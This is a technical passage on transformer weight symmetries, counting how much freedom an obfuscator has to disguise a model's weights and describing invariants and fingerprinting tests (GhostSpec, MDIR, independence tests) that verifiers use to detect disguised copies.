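The residual connection, which adds the 1, would not prevent rescaling by itself, because the up row has a bias $b$. The obfuscator could multiply the row by $c$ and replace the bias with $cb + c - 1$, which multiplies $u \cdot x + b + 1$ by $c$. With $c = 2$, an up value of 1 becomes 3, so the factor $z_u + 1$ doubles from 2 to 4, and halving the down column restores the output.

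Clamping also breaks this rescaling. Doubling $z_u + 1$ turns an up value of 5 into 11, which the model clamps to 7. The factor is then 8, and halving it gives 4 instead of the original 6. A sign change also fails in gpt-oss, although it works in DeepSeek-V4. In gpt-oss, $z_u + 1$ lies between −6 and 8 after clamping, and flipping its sign would require a range from −8 to 6. So a neuron that can reach both limits has no exact rescaling left.

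Up rows that can never reach the clamp limits can still be rescaled to some extent. The normalised input of gpt-oss has 2,880 coordinates and a length of about 54, so with gains folded in and no bias, an up row shorter than about 0.13 cannot produce a value above 7. The obfuscator can rescale such a row without changing the output, as long as the new row and bias also stay within the limits. For longer rows, moderate rescaling may still change few outputs, because the clamp is meant for rare outliers. A verifier should therefore allow for rescaled up rows in clamped models too.

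The same code alternates gate and up rows in one matrix, so a verifier has to separate them before comparing neurons. Microsoft's code for Phi-3-small used both this layout and the added 1 before gpt-oss did, and brwang asks about them in *custom GEGLU implementation*. The Phi-3-small code also clamps its values but uses an approximation of GELU.

### Attention with an output gate

Without a gate, the obfuscator can insert any invertible matrix between a head's values and its output matrix. Some newer models multiply the weighted sum of values, $y = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, by a gate before it reaches $W_O$:

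$$W_O\,(s \odot y), \qquad s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_s x_i).$$

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared more than 30 gating variants and found this position the most effective. It attributes part of the benefit to the gate preventing $W_V$ and $W_O$ from merging into a single linear map. Without the gate, that merging lets us insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two without changing the output, so the gate also removes most of this freedom.

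The head now has the structure of a SwiGLU neuron, with $y$ in place of the up values and $s$ in place of the activated gate. Godfrey and colleagues found that reordering the coordinates is the only change that can be moved from a sigmoid's input to its output. By the rule for entrywise products, a change to $y$ can therefore only reorder its coordinates in the same way and scale them.

For example, let $y = (1, 0)$ and $s = (0.5, 1)$, so the gated vector is $(0.5, 0)$. If the obfuscator rotates the values by 45 degrees, $y$ becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the gate reduces it to $(0.35, 0.71)$. Undoing the rotation in $W_O$ then gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ instead of $(0.5, 0)$. Multiplying the first value coordinate by −2 and dividing the matching column of $W_O$ by −2 still leaves the output unchanged.

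In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one value head but have separate gates. Reordering the value coordinates therefore requires the same reordering of the gate rows and output columns for every query head in the group. Rescaling the value coordinates leaves the gate rows unchanged but requires the inverse scaling in every output matrix in the group. If the example model had such gates, the symmetry between its value and output matrices would fall from 131,072 dimensions per layer to 8 × 128 = 1,024.

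The full-attention layers of Qwen3.5 work this way. MaxText's code documentation describes them as identical to those of Qwen3-Next, where an enlarged query matrix produces both the queries and one gate value for each coordinate of each query head. The model card for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from Qwen (2026) lists 16 query heads and 2 key-value heads of dimension 256. The gate therefore leaves 512 scales per full-attention layer, compared with 131,072 dimensions without it.

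A gate with one number per head still lets any invertible matrix cancel between $W_V$ and $W_O$, because a number commutes with every matrix. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each head computes a number between zero and one and multiplies its whole output by it. The paper also shows that this gate is equivalent to enlarging the denominator of the softmax, so it changes the attention weights but not the coordinates of the values.

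Qiu and colleagues also tried adding the gate's output to $y$ instead of multiplying $y$ by it, with SiLU as the activation. The obfuscator would then have to apply the same matrix to both terms of the sum, and that matrix could only reorder entries, because no other change passes through SiLU. The table compares these designs for one value head of dimension 256, taking each group of heads separately.

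| Output gate | Allowed changes between values and outputs | Continuous dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | 65,536 |
| One number per head | any invertible matrix | 65,536 |
| One number per coordinate, multiplied | reordering and nonzero scales | 256 |
| One number per coordinate, added after SiLU | reordering | 0 |

The choice between the two multiplying gates makes little difference to quality. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on a 15-billion-parameter model, a gate for every coordinate added 201 million parameters and lowered average perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, while one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters and lowered it to 5.79.

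## How much freedom is left in a whole model?

The known continuous symmetries of the example model, which has 8 billion weights, add up to about 13.3 million dimensions. Nearly two thirds of these come from rotating the residual stream, and about 0.25% come from the queries and keys. Several proofs show that the list of known symmetries is complete for a single attention layer, but no such proof is known for a whole model.

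### The total for the example model

The LayerNorm column describes the same model with LayerNorm in place of RMSNorm, still without biases or offsets.

| Change | Calculation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or 4,095 × 4,094 / 2 with LayerNorm | 8,386,560 | 8,382,465 |
| Values and outputs | 32 layers × 8 value heads × 128² | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
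| Scaling up rows and down columns | 32 layers × 14,336 neurons | 458,752 | 458,752 |
| Moving scale between gains and reading matrices | 65 normalisations × 4,096 | 266,240 | 266,240 |
| Queries and keys under RoPE | 32 layers × 8 key heads × 64 pairs × 2 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Adding constants inside layers | 32 layers × 53,248 rows and columns | 0 | 1,703,936 |
| Adding constants to embeddings and output layer | 2 × 128,256 tokens | 0 | 256,512 |
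| Total | | 13,338,624 | 15,294,977 |

Without RoPE, the queries and keys would have as much freedom as the values and outputs, and the RMSNorm total would be 17,500,160. RoPE therefore removes about 24 per cent of the model's freedom. The LayerNorm total is almost two million higher because of the constants, which a verifier can remove by centring the matrices.

The table leaves out two small items. The first is rescaling the whole stream, which would add one dimension if the small constant in RMSNorm were zero. The second comes from Zhao and colleagues, who point out that adding the same vector to every row of a matrix just before a softmax doesn't change the softmax's output. If the model's output is the probability of each next token, the obfuscator can do this to the output layer, which adds 4,096 dimensions in the RMSNorm model. The scores before the softmax would all shift by the same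 amount, so someone who can see them would notice.

Other design choices can matter more than RoPE. If the example model used one matrix for both embeddings and output, it would lose the whole rotation and the exchange with the final gains, leaving 4,947,968 dimensions. Adding normalisation with gains to the queries and keys would barely change the total, because it would only cut their 32,768 dimensions to 3,328.

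The obfuscator can also reorder parts of the model, which adds no dimensions:

| Reordering | Arrangements per layer | Bits to specify, all 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 14,336! | about 5.7 million |
| Groups of heads, and query heads within each group | 8! × (4!)⁸ | about 1,660 |

The continuous groups already contain the other reorderings. Reordering the stream's coordinates is an orthogonal transformation, and reordering a value head's coordinates is an invertible one. The groups also contain sign flips of up rows, which are scalings by −1.

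### Why the dimensions add up

The parts can be combined freely because most of them act on opposite sides of the weight matrices. Changes inside a head or an MLP multiply reading matrices from the left and writing matrices from the right, while the rotation of the residual stream multiplies each from the other side. For example, a value matrix becomes $B W_V Q^\top$ whether the obfuscator applies the head change $B$ or the rotation $Q$ first.

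Gains are the exception because they sit between the stream and the matrix that reads from it, where the rotation also acts. The obfuscator can avoid a conflict by folding the gains into that matrix, rotating the result, and then choosing any new nonzero gains.

Adding the dimensions also requires that two different combinations never produce the same weights. If they did, applying one and undoing the other would be a combination that leaves every weight as it was, without being the identity. For generic weights, no such combination exists:

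- The gains stay the same, so no scale has moved between them and the reading matrices.
- The embedding matrix stays the same, so $QE = E$. The token vectors span all 4,096 dimensions, which forces $Q = I$.
- With $Q = I$, each value head satisfies $B W_V = W_V$. The 128 rows of $W_V$ are independent, so $B = I$. The same argument works for the queries and keys.
- An up row satisfies $cu = u$, so $c = 1$.

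Reordering neurons or heads doesn't help either, because in a generic model they all differ. The same argument applies to the LayerNorm model once its matrices are centred, and the constants then add their own dimensions.

*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) states this property only for the attention symmetries. It says that the group of these symmetries acts freely on generic weights, so each model with such weights belongs to a family of equivalent models that has the same dimension as the group.

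### Earlier counts

van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, also counts the freedom of a whole stack. He gives each matrix its own transformation and then works out which transformations have to agree. The skip connections force all the rotations of the stream to be the same, while each head keeps two invertible matrices of its own. For $L$ layers with $h$ heads of dimension $d$ and a stream of width $n$, his formula for LayerNorm models is

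$$2Lhd^2 + \tfrac12 (n-1)(n-2).$$

GPT-2 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, head dimension 64 and width 768. The formula gives 1,179,648 + 293,761 = 1,473,409 dimensions, or 1.3 per cent of the 117 million parameters that van Nierop lists. The first term matches Wang and Wang's count of over 1.1 million, so the two counts differ only by the second term, which counts rotations of the residual stream.

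GPT-2 can't use that rotation without a change to its architecture, because it uses the same matrix for embeddings and output. Van Nierop avoids this problem by directly transforming the vectors that enter and leave the stack. His formula also omits some of GPT-2's freedom, such as its 9,216 key-bias entries, which don't affect the output, and 110,592 constants that LayerNorm allows inside the layers.

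For the largest original LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, van Nierop reports 201 million dimensions of weight symmetry. This is too high because the formula ignores RoPE. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads of dimension 128, so RoPE cuts the freedom in its queries and keys from 83.9 million dimensions to 0.66 million. The total for attention and the residual stream is then about 118 million.

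van Nierop says that his group may not be the full one, and it isn't. He concludes that the MLP's nonlinearity allows no change to the neurons at all, but they can always be reordered, and the ReLU neurons in his example can also be scaled.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) also includes reorderings of the residual stream's coordinates, but no other changes to the stream. Theus and colleagues come closest to the list in the table. To align two models, they look for one orthogonal matrix for the whole stream and separate reorderings of the neurons and heads in each layer.

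### Is Wang and Wang's whole-model group complete?

Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it connects any two sets of weights that compute the same function. Wang and Wang prove this for attention and then give the group of a full model with $L$ layers as a product,

$$G_{\text{Model}} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} G_{\text{Layer}}^{(l)}.$$

Each factor contains the reorderings of one layer's heads and the matrices $A$ and $B$ for each head. RoPE restricts $A$ to one complex number per rotary pair.

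This formula leaves out some of the symmetries of a model's weights. Swapping two neurons in one of GPT-2's MLPs keeps the output the same, but the product doesn't include this swap because none of its members changes an MLP's weights. It also doesn't include the rotation of a Llama model's residual stream. That rotation changes every layer at once and multiplies the attention matrices on the side that faces the stream, while the product's members act only on the side that faces the head.

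The formula makes more sense as a list of the changes to attention weights that keep all other weights fixed. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* supports this reading, saying that the earlier paper completely characterises the symmetries of attention heads and that these symmetries leave the MLP weights unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes the result in the same limited way. But *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete characterisation for standard transformer architectures, which could easily mislead someone looking for a checklist.

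Even for attention, the formula needs adjusting for many current models. Wang and Wang include LLaMA and Qwen among their architectures but give every query head its own $A$ and $B$. With 32 heads per layer, the example model would then have 32 × 32 × (128 + 128²), or 16.9 million, dimensions of attention freedom. Grouped-query attention ties the query heads together in groups of four, so the correct figure is 4.2 million. Query-key normalisation, which Qwen3 uses, also rules out most of the complex numbers.

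The proof also assumes that the inputs can vary each head's attention separately. This is easy to satisfy if a layer can receive arbitrary vectors, but a layer deep in a model receives only what the earlier layers produce.

Their GPT-2 experiments don't settle the question either. The changes they tested outside their group caused large errors, but they didn't test swapping two MLP neurons, which is also outside the group and causes no error.

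### Why a proof for one layer does not cover a stack

For one attention layer, there is strong evidence that the list of known symmetries is complete. Tran and colleagues proved it with and without RoPE, and *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* independently proves that generic weights have no hidden symmetries in plain multi-head attention. In 2026, Tran and colleagues wrote that they knew of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model. This is compatible with Wang and Wang's result if theirs is about attention alone.

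The theorem for one layer assumes two layers that compute the same function, but two equivalent models can have layers that compute different functions, so we can't apply it to each layer in turn. For example, if the obfuscator rotates the stream by $Q$, a block that used to turn $x$ into $y$ now turns $Qx$ into $Qy$. A proof for the whole model would first have to show that the streams of equivalent models can differ only by such a rotation, and not by some nonlinear map that later layers undo.

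A proof would also have to rule out changes in one layer that another layer cancels. Suppose two blocks have no normalisation or activation, and the first adds $a$ times the stream while the second adds $b$ times the result. Together they multiply the stream by $(1 + a)(1 + b)$, which is 6 for both $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$. The obfuscator could therefore weaken the first block and strengthen the second without changing the output. Normalisation and activations probably prevent such changes in a real transformer, but nobody has proved that they prevent all of them.

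Proofs for whole stacks exist for simpler networks. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, two feedforward networks with tanh activations that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips, under known conditions. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) covers networks with skip connections. If the activation is a generic polynomial of degree five or higher, the function determines generic weights uniquely at any depth and width. The paper also shows that when the activation is a single power, skip connections remove the continuous symmetries that a plain network has. But these networks have neither softmax attention nor RMSNorm.

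Attention without softmax is closer to a transformer. Zhao and colleagues describe a proof by Henry and others for stacks of such layers without skip connections. One of the symmetries inserts an invertible matrix between the values of one layer and the queries and keys of the next, so a product of separate groups for each layer would not include it. Another rescales a layer's query-key product and compensates in its values. Henry and others conjecture that restoring the softmax breaks only this scaling symmetry, and they checked it numerically.

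Not knowing the full group also makes experiments harder to interpret. Tran and colleagues trained pairs of models and looked for a straight line between their weights along which the loss stays low. When they reinitialised and retrained every layer, they found such lines only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three language modelling datasets. They say this doesn't prove that no such line exists, because finding one requires aligning the models under all their symmetries. Their alignment didn't include a rotation of the stream. Theus and colleagues did include one and found low-loss lines between GPT-2 models, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

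A verifier checking whether two models are equivalent has a similar problem. If the known symmetries turn one model exactly into the other, the two compute the same function, even if the list of symmetries is incomplete. If they don't, the models may still be equivalent through a symmetry that nobody has described.

### Testing the count numerically

We can check for missing continuous symmetries without a general proof by measuring the functional dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights changes the function, to first order. We compute it by taking the derivative of the outputs with respect to each weight, on many inputs, and finding the rank of the resulting matrix.

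For example, take a SwiGLU neuron with a single input $x$ and weights $g$, $u = 3$ and $w = 2$. Its output is $w\,u\,x\,\mathrm{SiLU}(gx)$, and the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $u$ are

$$3x\,\mathrm{SiLU}(gx) \quad \text{and} \quad 2x\,\mathrm{SiLU}(gx).$$

The derivatives with respect to $u$ and $w$ are proportional at every input, so they add only one to the rank. The derivative with respect to $g$ is not proportional to them, so it adds another. The neuron therefore has three weights but functional dimension 2, which leaves one free dimension, the relative scale of $u$ and $w$.

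*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the rank on a finite set of inputs can be lower than the true rank but never higher. Suppose a small transformer has $P$ weights and the known symmetries account for $s$ dimensions. If the rank reaches $P - s$ on some set of inputs, no continuous symmetries are missing at those weights. With smooth activations, the same is true of generic weights in any model of that shape. The test would take far too much computation for a model with 8 billion weights, and it can't detect equivalent weights that can't be reached through a continuous path of equivalent models.

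If the list for the example model is complete, its functional dimension is about 8.02 billion. There is some evidence that functional dimension is a better guide than parameter count to how much a model can memorise. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention* varied the number of heads while keeping the parameter count fixed, and the amount that models could memorise per parameter changed. Dividing the memorised amount by functional dimension instead removed most of this variation.

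### Extra freedom at special weights

All these counts are for generic weights. A model with unused or duplicate parts can have much more freedom, as the table shows for the example model.

| Special part | What the obfuscator can change | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons with the same gate and up rows | how the sum of their down columns is divided | 4,096 |
| Neuron with a zero down column | its gate and up rows | 8,192 |
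| Value coordinate with a zero row in $W_V$ | the matching columns of $W_O$ in four heads | 16,384 |
| Rotary pair with two zero key rows | the matching query rows in four heads | 32,768 |
| Query head with a zero block in $W_O$ | its rows of $W_Q$ | 524,288 |
| Layer with zero $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ | all its reading matrices | 142,606,336 |

A single unused rotary pair thus has as much freedom as all the queries and keys of a generic model. RoPE makes this case rarer, because both key rows of the pair have to be zero. If only the second row is zero, the key pair is $(k, 0)$ and contributes

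$$k\,(q_1 \cos n\varphi + q_2 \sin n\varphi)$$

to the score at distance $n$. Both query coordinates still matter. In plain attention the contribution would be $k q_1$, and the row that produces $q_2$ would be free.

*Interfaces and Modules* describes the same division of outgoing weights between identical neurons in ordinary MLPs. The obfuscator can do something similar with an unused query head by copying into it the query rows of another head in the same group. Both heads then have the same attention weights and values, so the obfuscator can divide the copied head's output block between them in any way.

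An unused layer can also go anywhere in the stack, because it adds nothing to the residual stream. An obfuscator could insert one into a 32-layer model by giving it zero writing matrices and random reading matrices. The extra layer changes the architecture, so this isn't an exact weight symmetry of the original model, but a verifier who matches layers by number would then compare most of them with the wrong layer.

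At special weights, the equivalent models no longer form one smooth family. A SwiGLU neuron outputs zero for every input if its gate row, its up row or its down column is zero. Each condition leaves the neuron's other 8,192 weights free, so there are three families of unused neurons, which meet where more than one part is zero. If only the down column is zero, changing it would change the function in 4,096 independent directions, so the neuron's functional dimension is 4,096. If all three parts are zero, the neuron computes the same function, but its functional dimension is 0 because no small change to its weights affects the function to first order.

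*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of free dimensions in MLPs with polynomial activations. Each unused neuron adds as many dimensions to this bound as it has inputs. The paper also proves that, for generic weights and a generic activation of high enough degree, only finitely many sets of weights give the same function.

With SwiGLU, the weights that leave a neuron exactly unused form a negligible set, but ReLU neurons with biases can be unused over a whole region of weights. In the example model, a normalised input has length 64. If a ReLU neuron has an up row of length 0.1 and a bias of −7, its input is at most 6.4 − 7 = −0.6, so it always outputs zero, and it still does if the weights change slightly. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which wider ReLU networks were less likely to have such hidden symmetries and deeper ones were more likely to. A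 verifier therefore can't assume that ordinary training would almost never produce unused neurons in a ReLU model.

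## What stays the same when weights are disguised this way?

A verifier can compare two models by their invariants, which are quantities that the obfuscator's changes don't affect. Each RoPE head has two invariant matrices per rotary pair, and each SwiGLU neuron has a gate row whose norm is invariant. An exact copy has the same invariants as the original, up to rounding. Further training changes them, so in practice a verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

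The invariants below assume that the verifier has folded all gains into the reading matrices and, for LayerNorm models, centred the weights.

### Two matrices for every rotary pair

In plain attention, a head's queries and keys have a single invariant matrix, the product $W_Q^\top W_K$.

RoPE allows fewer changes, so more stays the same. Write $W_{Q,p}$ and $W_{K,p}$ for the two query rows and two key rows of rotary pair $p$, and $J$ for the quarter turn. The obfuscator can only choose a matrix $M = aI + bJ$ for each pair and make the replacements

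$$W_{Q,p} \to M W_{Q,p}, \qquad W_{K,p} \to M^{-\top} W_{K,p}.$$

Since $M^\top$ commutes with $J$, two products survive:

$$C_p = W_{Q,p}^\top W_{K,p}, \qquad S_p = W_{Q,p}^\top J\, W_{K,p}.$$

A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs and therefore 128 such matrices, where plain attention has one. The plain product is the sum of all the $C_p$, so it is still invariant under RoPE, but it misses differences that matter. Suppose $W_{Q,p}$ and $W_{K,p}$ are both the two-by-two identity, which gives $C_p = I$ and $S_p = J$. The stretch that multiplies the key by $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and the query by its inverse breaks a RoPE model. It leaves $C_p$ as it was, but turns $S_p$ into

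$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac14 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A verifier who computes only the plain product would wrongly conclude that the two heads are equivalent.

If the obfuscator also rotates the residual stream by $Q$, then $C_p$ becomes $Q C_p Q^\top$ and $S_p$ becomes $Q S_p Q^\top$. This changes the entries but not the singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) state the general rule in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*: multiplying a matrix by orthogonal matrices on either side leaves its singular values unchanged.

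The verifier can compute the nonzero singular values of $C_p$ and $S_p$ from two-by-two matrices, without building any 4,096-by-4,096 ones. Let $G_Q = W_{Q,p} W_{Q,p}^\top$ be the matrix of inner products between the pair's query rows, and define $G_K$ likewise for the keys. The squared nonzero singular values of $C_p$ are the eigenvalues of $G_Q G_K$, and those of $S_p$ are the eigenvalues of $G_Q J G_K J^\top$. For example, if the query rows are perpendicular with lengths 2 and 1, and the key rows are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 1, then $C_p$ has singular values 6 and 1, and $S_p$ has 3 and 2. Multiplying the two singular values always gives the same result for $C_p$ and $S_p$ (here 6), so each pair supplies three independent numbers. That makes 192 per query head, compared with 128 singular values for the plain query-key product. After matching the heads, the verifier can compare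 these numbers pair by pair.

For values and outputs, the invariant matrix is $W_O W_V$, which has 128 nonzero singular values per head. *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026) develops more elaborate invariants for testing whether attention layers are equivalent and tries them with 4 to 24 heads. A verifier who can read the weights can simply compare the matrix products, because for generic weights these determine whether two attention layers compute the same function.

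### The length of a gate row

Reordering SwiGLU neurons, rescaling their up rows and rotating the stream all leave the length of each gate row unchanged. For example, a quarter turn takes the gate row $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$, and both have length 5. The verifier can therefore sort and compare the 14,336 gate lengths in one layer of the example model. The product of the lengths of a neuron's up and down vectors also stays the same.

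In a ReLU MLP, rescaling can change the lengths of a neuron's input row and output column, but not their product. For example, lengths of 5 and 2 can become 1 and 10. The obfuscator could give every neuron an input row of length 1, so that the input lengths would carry no information.

Sorted lengths are weak evidence by themselves, since two unrelated layers may have similar distributions of lengths. Inner products between gate rows are much more specific. The same rotation acts on the whole model, so it preserves even the inner product of a gate row in layer 3 with one in layer 20. Token embeddings are even easier to compare, because the verifier already knows from the tokenizer which vector belongs to which token.

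| Part of the example model | What survives all known exact symmetries |
|---|---|
| Rotary pair in a query head and its key head | singular values of $C_p$ and $S_p$ |
| Value head and one of its output blocks | singular values of $W_O W_V$, up to a common factor |
| SwiGLU neuron | gate length; product of up and down lengths, up to a common factor |
| Plain ReLU neuron, if the model had them | product of input and output lengths, up to a common factor |
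| Two tokens | inner product of their embeddings, up to a common factor |

The common factors come from rescaling the whole stream.

### GhostSpec and its proof

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, present GhostSpec, a fingerprint built from singular values of $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. It uses the matrices of a whole layer, which adds up the products of all heads. GhostSpec keeps the largest singular values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm first finds the best pairing. A final formula turns the average difference $d$ into a similarity score,

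$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1000(d - 0.00371)}},$$

so two identical fingerprints score 0.9761, not 1.

GhostSpec was tested on 55 pairs of models, each matching Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B with a fine-tuned, pruned, merged, expanded or unrelated model. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed copies and false alarms, was 0.987. This is somewhat inflated because the threshold was chosen on the same pairs. With the thresholds fixed, GhostSpec also classified 12 pairs from two Qwen2.5 families correctly. In one of these, a second version of the score, based on correlations, gave an unrelated model 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

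Wang and colleagues tested disguises by scaling and permuting the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat. The singular values of the four separate attention matrices gave a similarity of only 0.2585 to the original model, while the singular values of the matrices' products gave the full 0.9761.

The paper's appendix calls the query-key change "RoPE-compatible", but the proof contains no rotary matrix. It inserts a block-diagonal matrix $P$ into the queries and its inverse transpose into the keys, and shows that they cancel in the plain product. The same proof would also hold for the stretch by $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$. To show that the change preserves a RoPE model, the proof would also need $P$ to commute with the rotations. This gap doesn't affect the fingerprint, because $W_Q^\top W_K$ is unchanged by every invertible $P$, including the few that RoPE allows. But the fingerprint doesn't use the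 extra information in the separate pairs.

A more practical problem is that GhostSpec's formulas leave out the gains. Suppose a query-key product is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and both gains are 1. If the obfuscator raises the first gain to 3 and divides the matching columns of the reading matrices by 3, the model's output stays the same but the product becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13, 1)$. Folding the gains into the reading matrices before computing the product removes this weakness.

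GhostSpec's variant for MLPs has a similar gap. It uses singular values of the up and down matrices, and it scored fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B above 0.96 and unrelated models near zero. Reordering doesn't change these singular values, but rescaling does. For example, two perpendicular up rows of length 1 give singular values 1 and 1, and tripling the first row gives 3 and 1. The gate matrix would be a better choice, since the obfuscator can only reorder and rotate its rows, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

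*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) tests another spectral fingerprint by multiplying the queries by a random number and dividing the keys by it, doing the same with values and outputs, and separately shuffling the MLP neurons. The fingerprint's similarity to the original stayed at 1 for three 7-billion-parameter models, while PCS, an older method, degraded substantially. However, scaling each matrix by a single number is a mild disguise compared with what the symmetries permit.

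### Undoing the disguise

Instead of comparing invariants, the verifier can try to find the change that turns one model into the other. The matching algorithm of Tran and colleagues does this for attention layers in two stages. It first pairs up the heads so that the total squared difference between their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ is as small as possible. Then, for each pair of heads, it looks for the matrix $U$ that minimises

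$$\|W_Q - U W_Q'\|^2 + \|W_K - U^{-\top} W_K'\|^2,$$

where primes mark the second model. In plain attention, the algorithm searches for $U$ by gradient descent, starting from the best orthogonal matrix.

With RoPE, the problem splits into 64 separate two-dimensional ones. Combine the two rows of each pair into one complex vector, $q$ for the query and $k$ for the key. The unknown is a scale $\rho$ and an angle. With $\alpha$ for the complex inner product of $q$ and $q'$, and $\beta$ for that of $k$ and $k'$, the best angle for a given $\rho$ follows directly. What remains to minimise is

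$$\rho^2 \|q'\|^2 + \frac{\|k'\|^2}{\rho^2} - 2\left|\rho\alpha + \frac{\beta}{\rho}\right|,$$

a function of one positive number, plus a constant. Suppose $q' = k' = 1$, and the other model has $q = 2\mathrm{i}$ and $k = \mathrm{i}/2$. Then the minimum is at $\rho = 2$ with an angle of 90 degrees, and the total error there is zero.

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on small six-layer image and text models whose first attention layer they had retrained from different starting points. They measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of two such models. Matching only the order of the heads left 62 to 91 per cent of the original rise, while the full algorithm left 7 to 12 per cent.

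These models shared the rest of their weights, so their residual streams had the same coordinates. If the obfuscator has rotated the stream, the verifier must estimate that rotation before using the algorithm. The first stage also subtracts the mean of each row of the query-key product, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. This is harmless with LayerNorm, whose output coordinates sum to zero once the gains are folded in, but with RMSNorm it discards real information.

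### Tests that give p-values

To use a similarity score, someone has to choose a threshold from examples. A p-value is easier to interpret because it is the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each row of one model's up-projection matrix to a similar row of the other's. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most neurons match the neuron with the same index. If the models are unrelated, the matching is a random permutation, because random initialisation and ordinary training don't depend on how the neurons are numbered. This makes the p-values exact. Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, all 69 related pairs had p-values below $10^{-307}$, while the 141 unrelated pairs had p-values consistent with chance.

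Shuffling the neurons defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed another. It runs both models on the same text, matches the neurons once by their gate values and once by their up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. The test relies on the conjecture that gate and up rows can only be reordered together. For generic SwiGLU weights this is true, by the complex-number argument for SwiGLU neurons. They also replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 7B, one at a time, with new ones twice as wide and trained each to imitate the old one. The test still linked every retrained MLP to Llama 2 7B, from which Vicuna derives, with values of $10^{-26}$ or less. (These values aren't proven p-values, but they behaved like p-values on the unrelated pairs.)

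The published version matches neurons by cosine similarity. If the obfuscator flips the signs of all rows of the up projection and all columns of the down projection, neurons that truly correspond have a cosine of −1, so the method avoids pairing them. Using the absolute value of the cosine should fix this.

Zhang and Goldstein start from the embeddings. Their method, MDIR, computes the orthogonal matrix that best aligns the embeddings of tokens that both models share, and then finds the reordering closest to it. For width $n$, the p-value is at most about

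$$n!\; e^{-t^2/2},$$

where $t$ measures the agreement between the two matrices and equals $n$ if they are identical. The factor $n!$ allows for the number of reorderings tried. At width 4,096, $t$ has to exceed about 245, or 6 per cent of its maximum, before the bound falls below 1.

MDIR perfectly separated related from unrelated models on LeaFBench, a benchmark for this task. In another experiment, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5 0.5B and trained new ones for a different tokenizer, starting from zero. After 4.8 billion tokens, MDIR matched all 896 stream coordinates correctly. The new embeddings had to fit the other weights, which still used the old coordinates, so replacing one matrix is not enough to hide a model's coordinates.

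But this p-value only measures closeness to a reordering. A random rotation of the stream, which Llama models allow, would make a copy look unrelated. The verifier should then check how well the estimated rotation fits. In the example model, a rotation has 8.4 million degrees of freedom and the embeddings have 525 million entries, so a near-perfect fit would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their current method may miss some combinations of changes.

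Many other methods compare activations with linear CKA, a similarity measure that rotations don't affect, but its scores can mislead. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA reaches 0.976 with 200 text samples and 8,192 coordinates, but independent random vectors would score about the same, $1/(1 + 200/8192) \approx 0.976$. A corrected version of CKA removes this bias. *FNF* also found high CKA scores between clearly unrelated models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) instead applies linear CKA to fingerprints computed from the weights. When each fingerprint is a single list of numbers, CKA ignores the sign of their correlation, so lists with opposite trends can score as high as lists with the same trend.

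### Rounding in 16-bit formats

The symmetries are exact only in exact arithmetic. In *Verified neural compilation of RoPE and gauge equivalences in transformers*, Basu (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of the rule of one complex number per rotary pair, and explicitly limits them to real-number arithmetic.

Most open models store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. If the obfuscator rotates a matrix and saves it in this format, rounding can change each weight by up to 0.4 per cent. These errors largely cancel across a gate row of 4,096 weights, so the row's length typically changes by about 0.004 per cent. A verifier should therefore expect a copy that has had no further training to match very closely, but not exactly.

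Even reordering, which rounds no weights, can change the output slightly because it changes the order of additions. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 when added from left to right but 258 when the ones are added first. When Zhang and colleagues permuted a model's stream coordinates to test SELF, the output scores changed by 0.00008 and the fingerprint by 0.0049. Their linear mapping attacks changed the fingerprint by at most 0.0259.

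Rounding also limits which changes an obfuscator can use in practice. For instance, take two value coordinates $(1, 0)$ and

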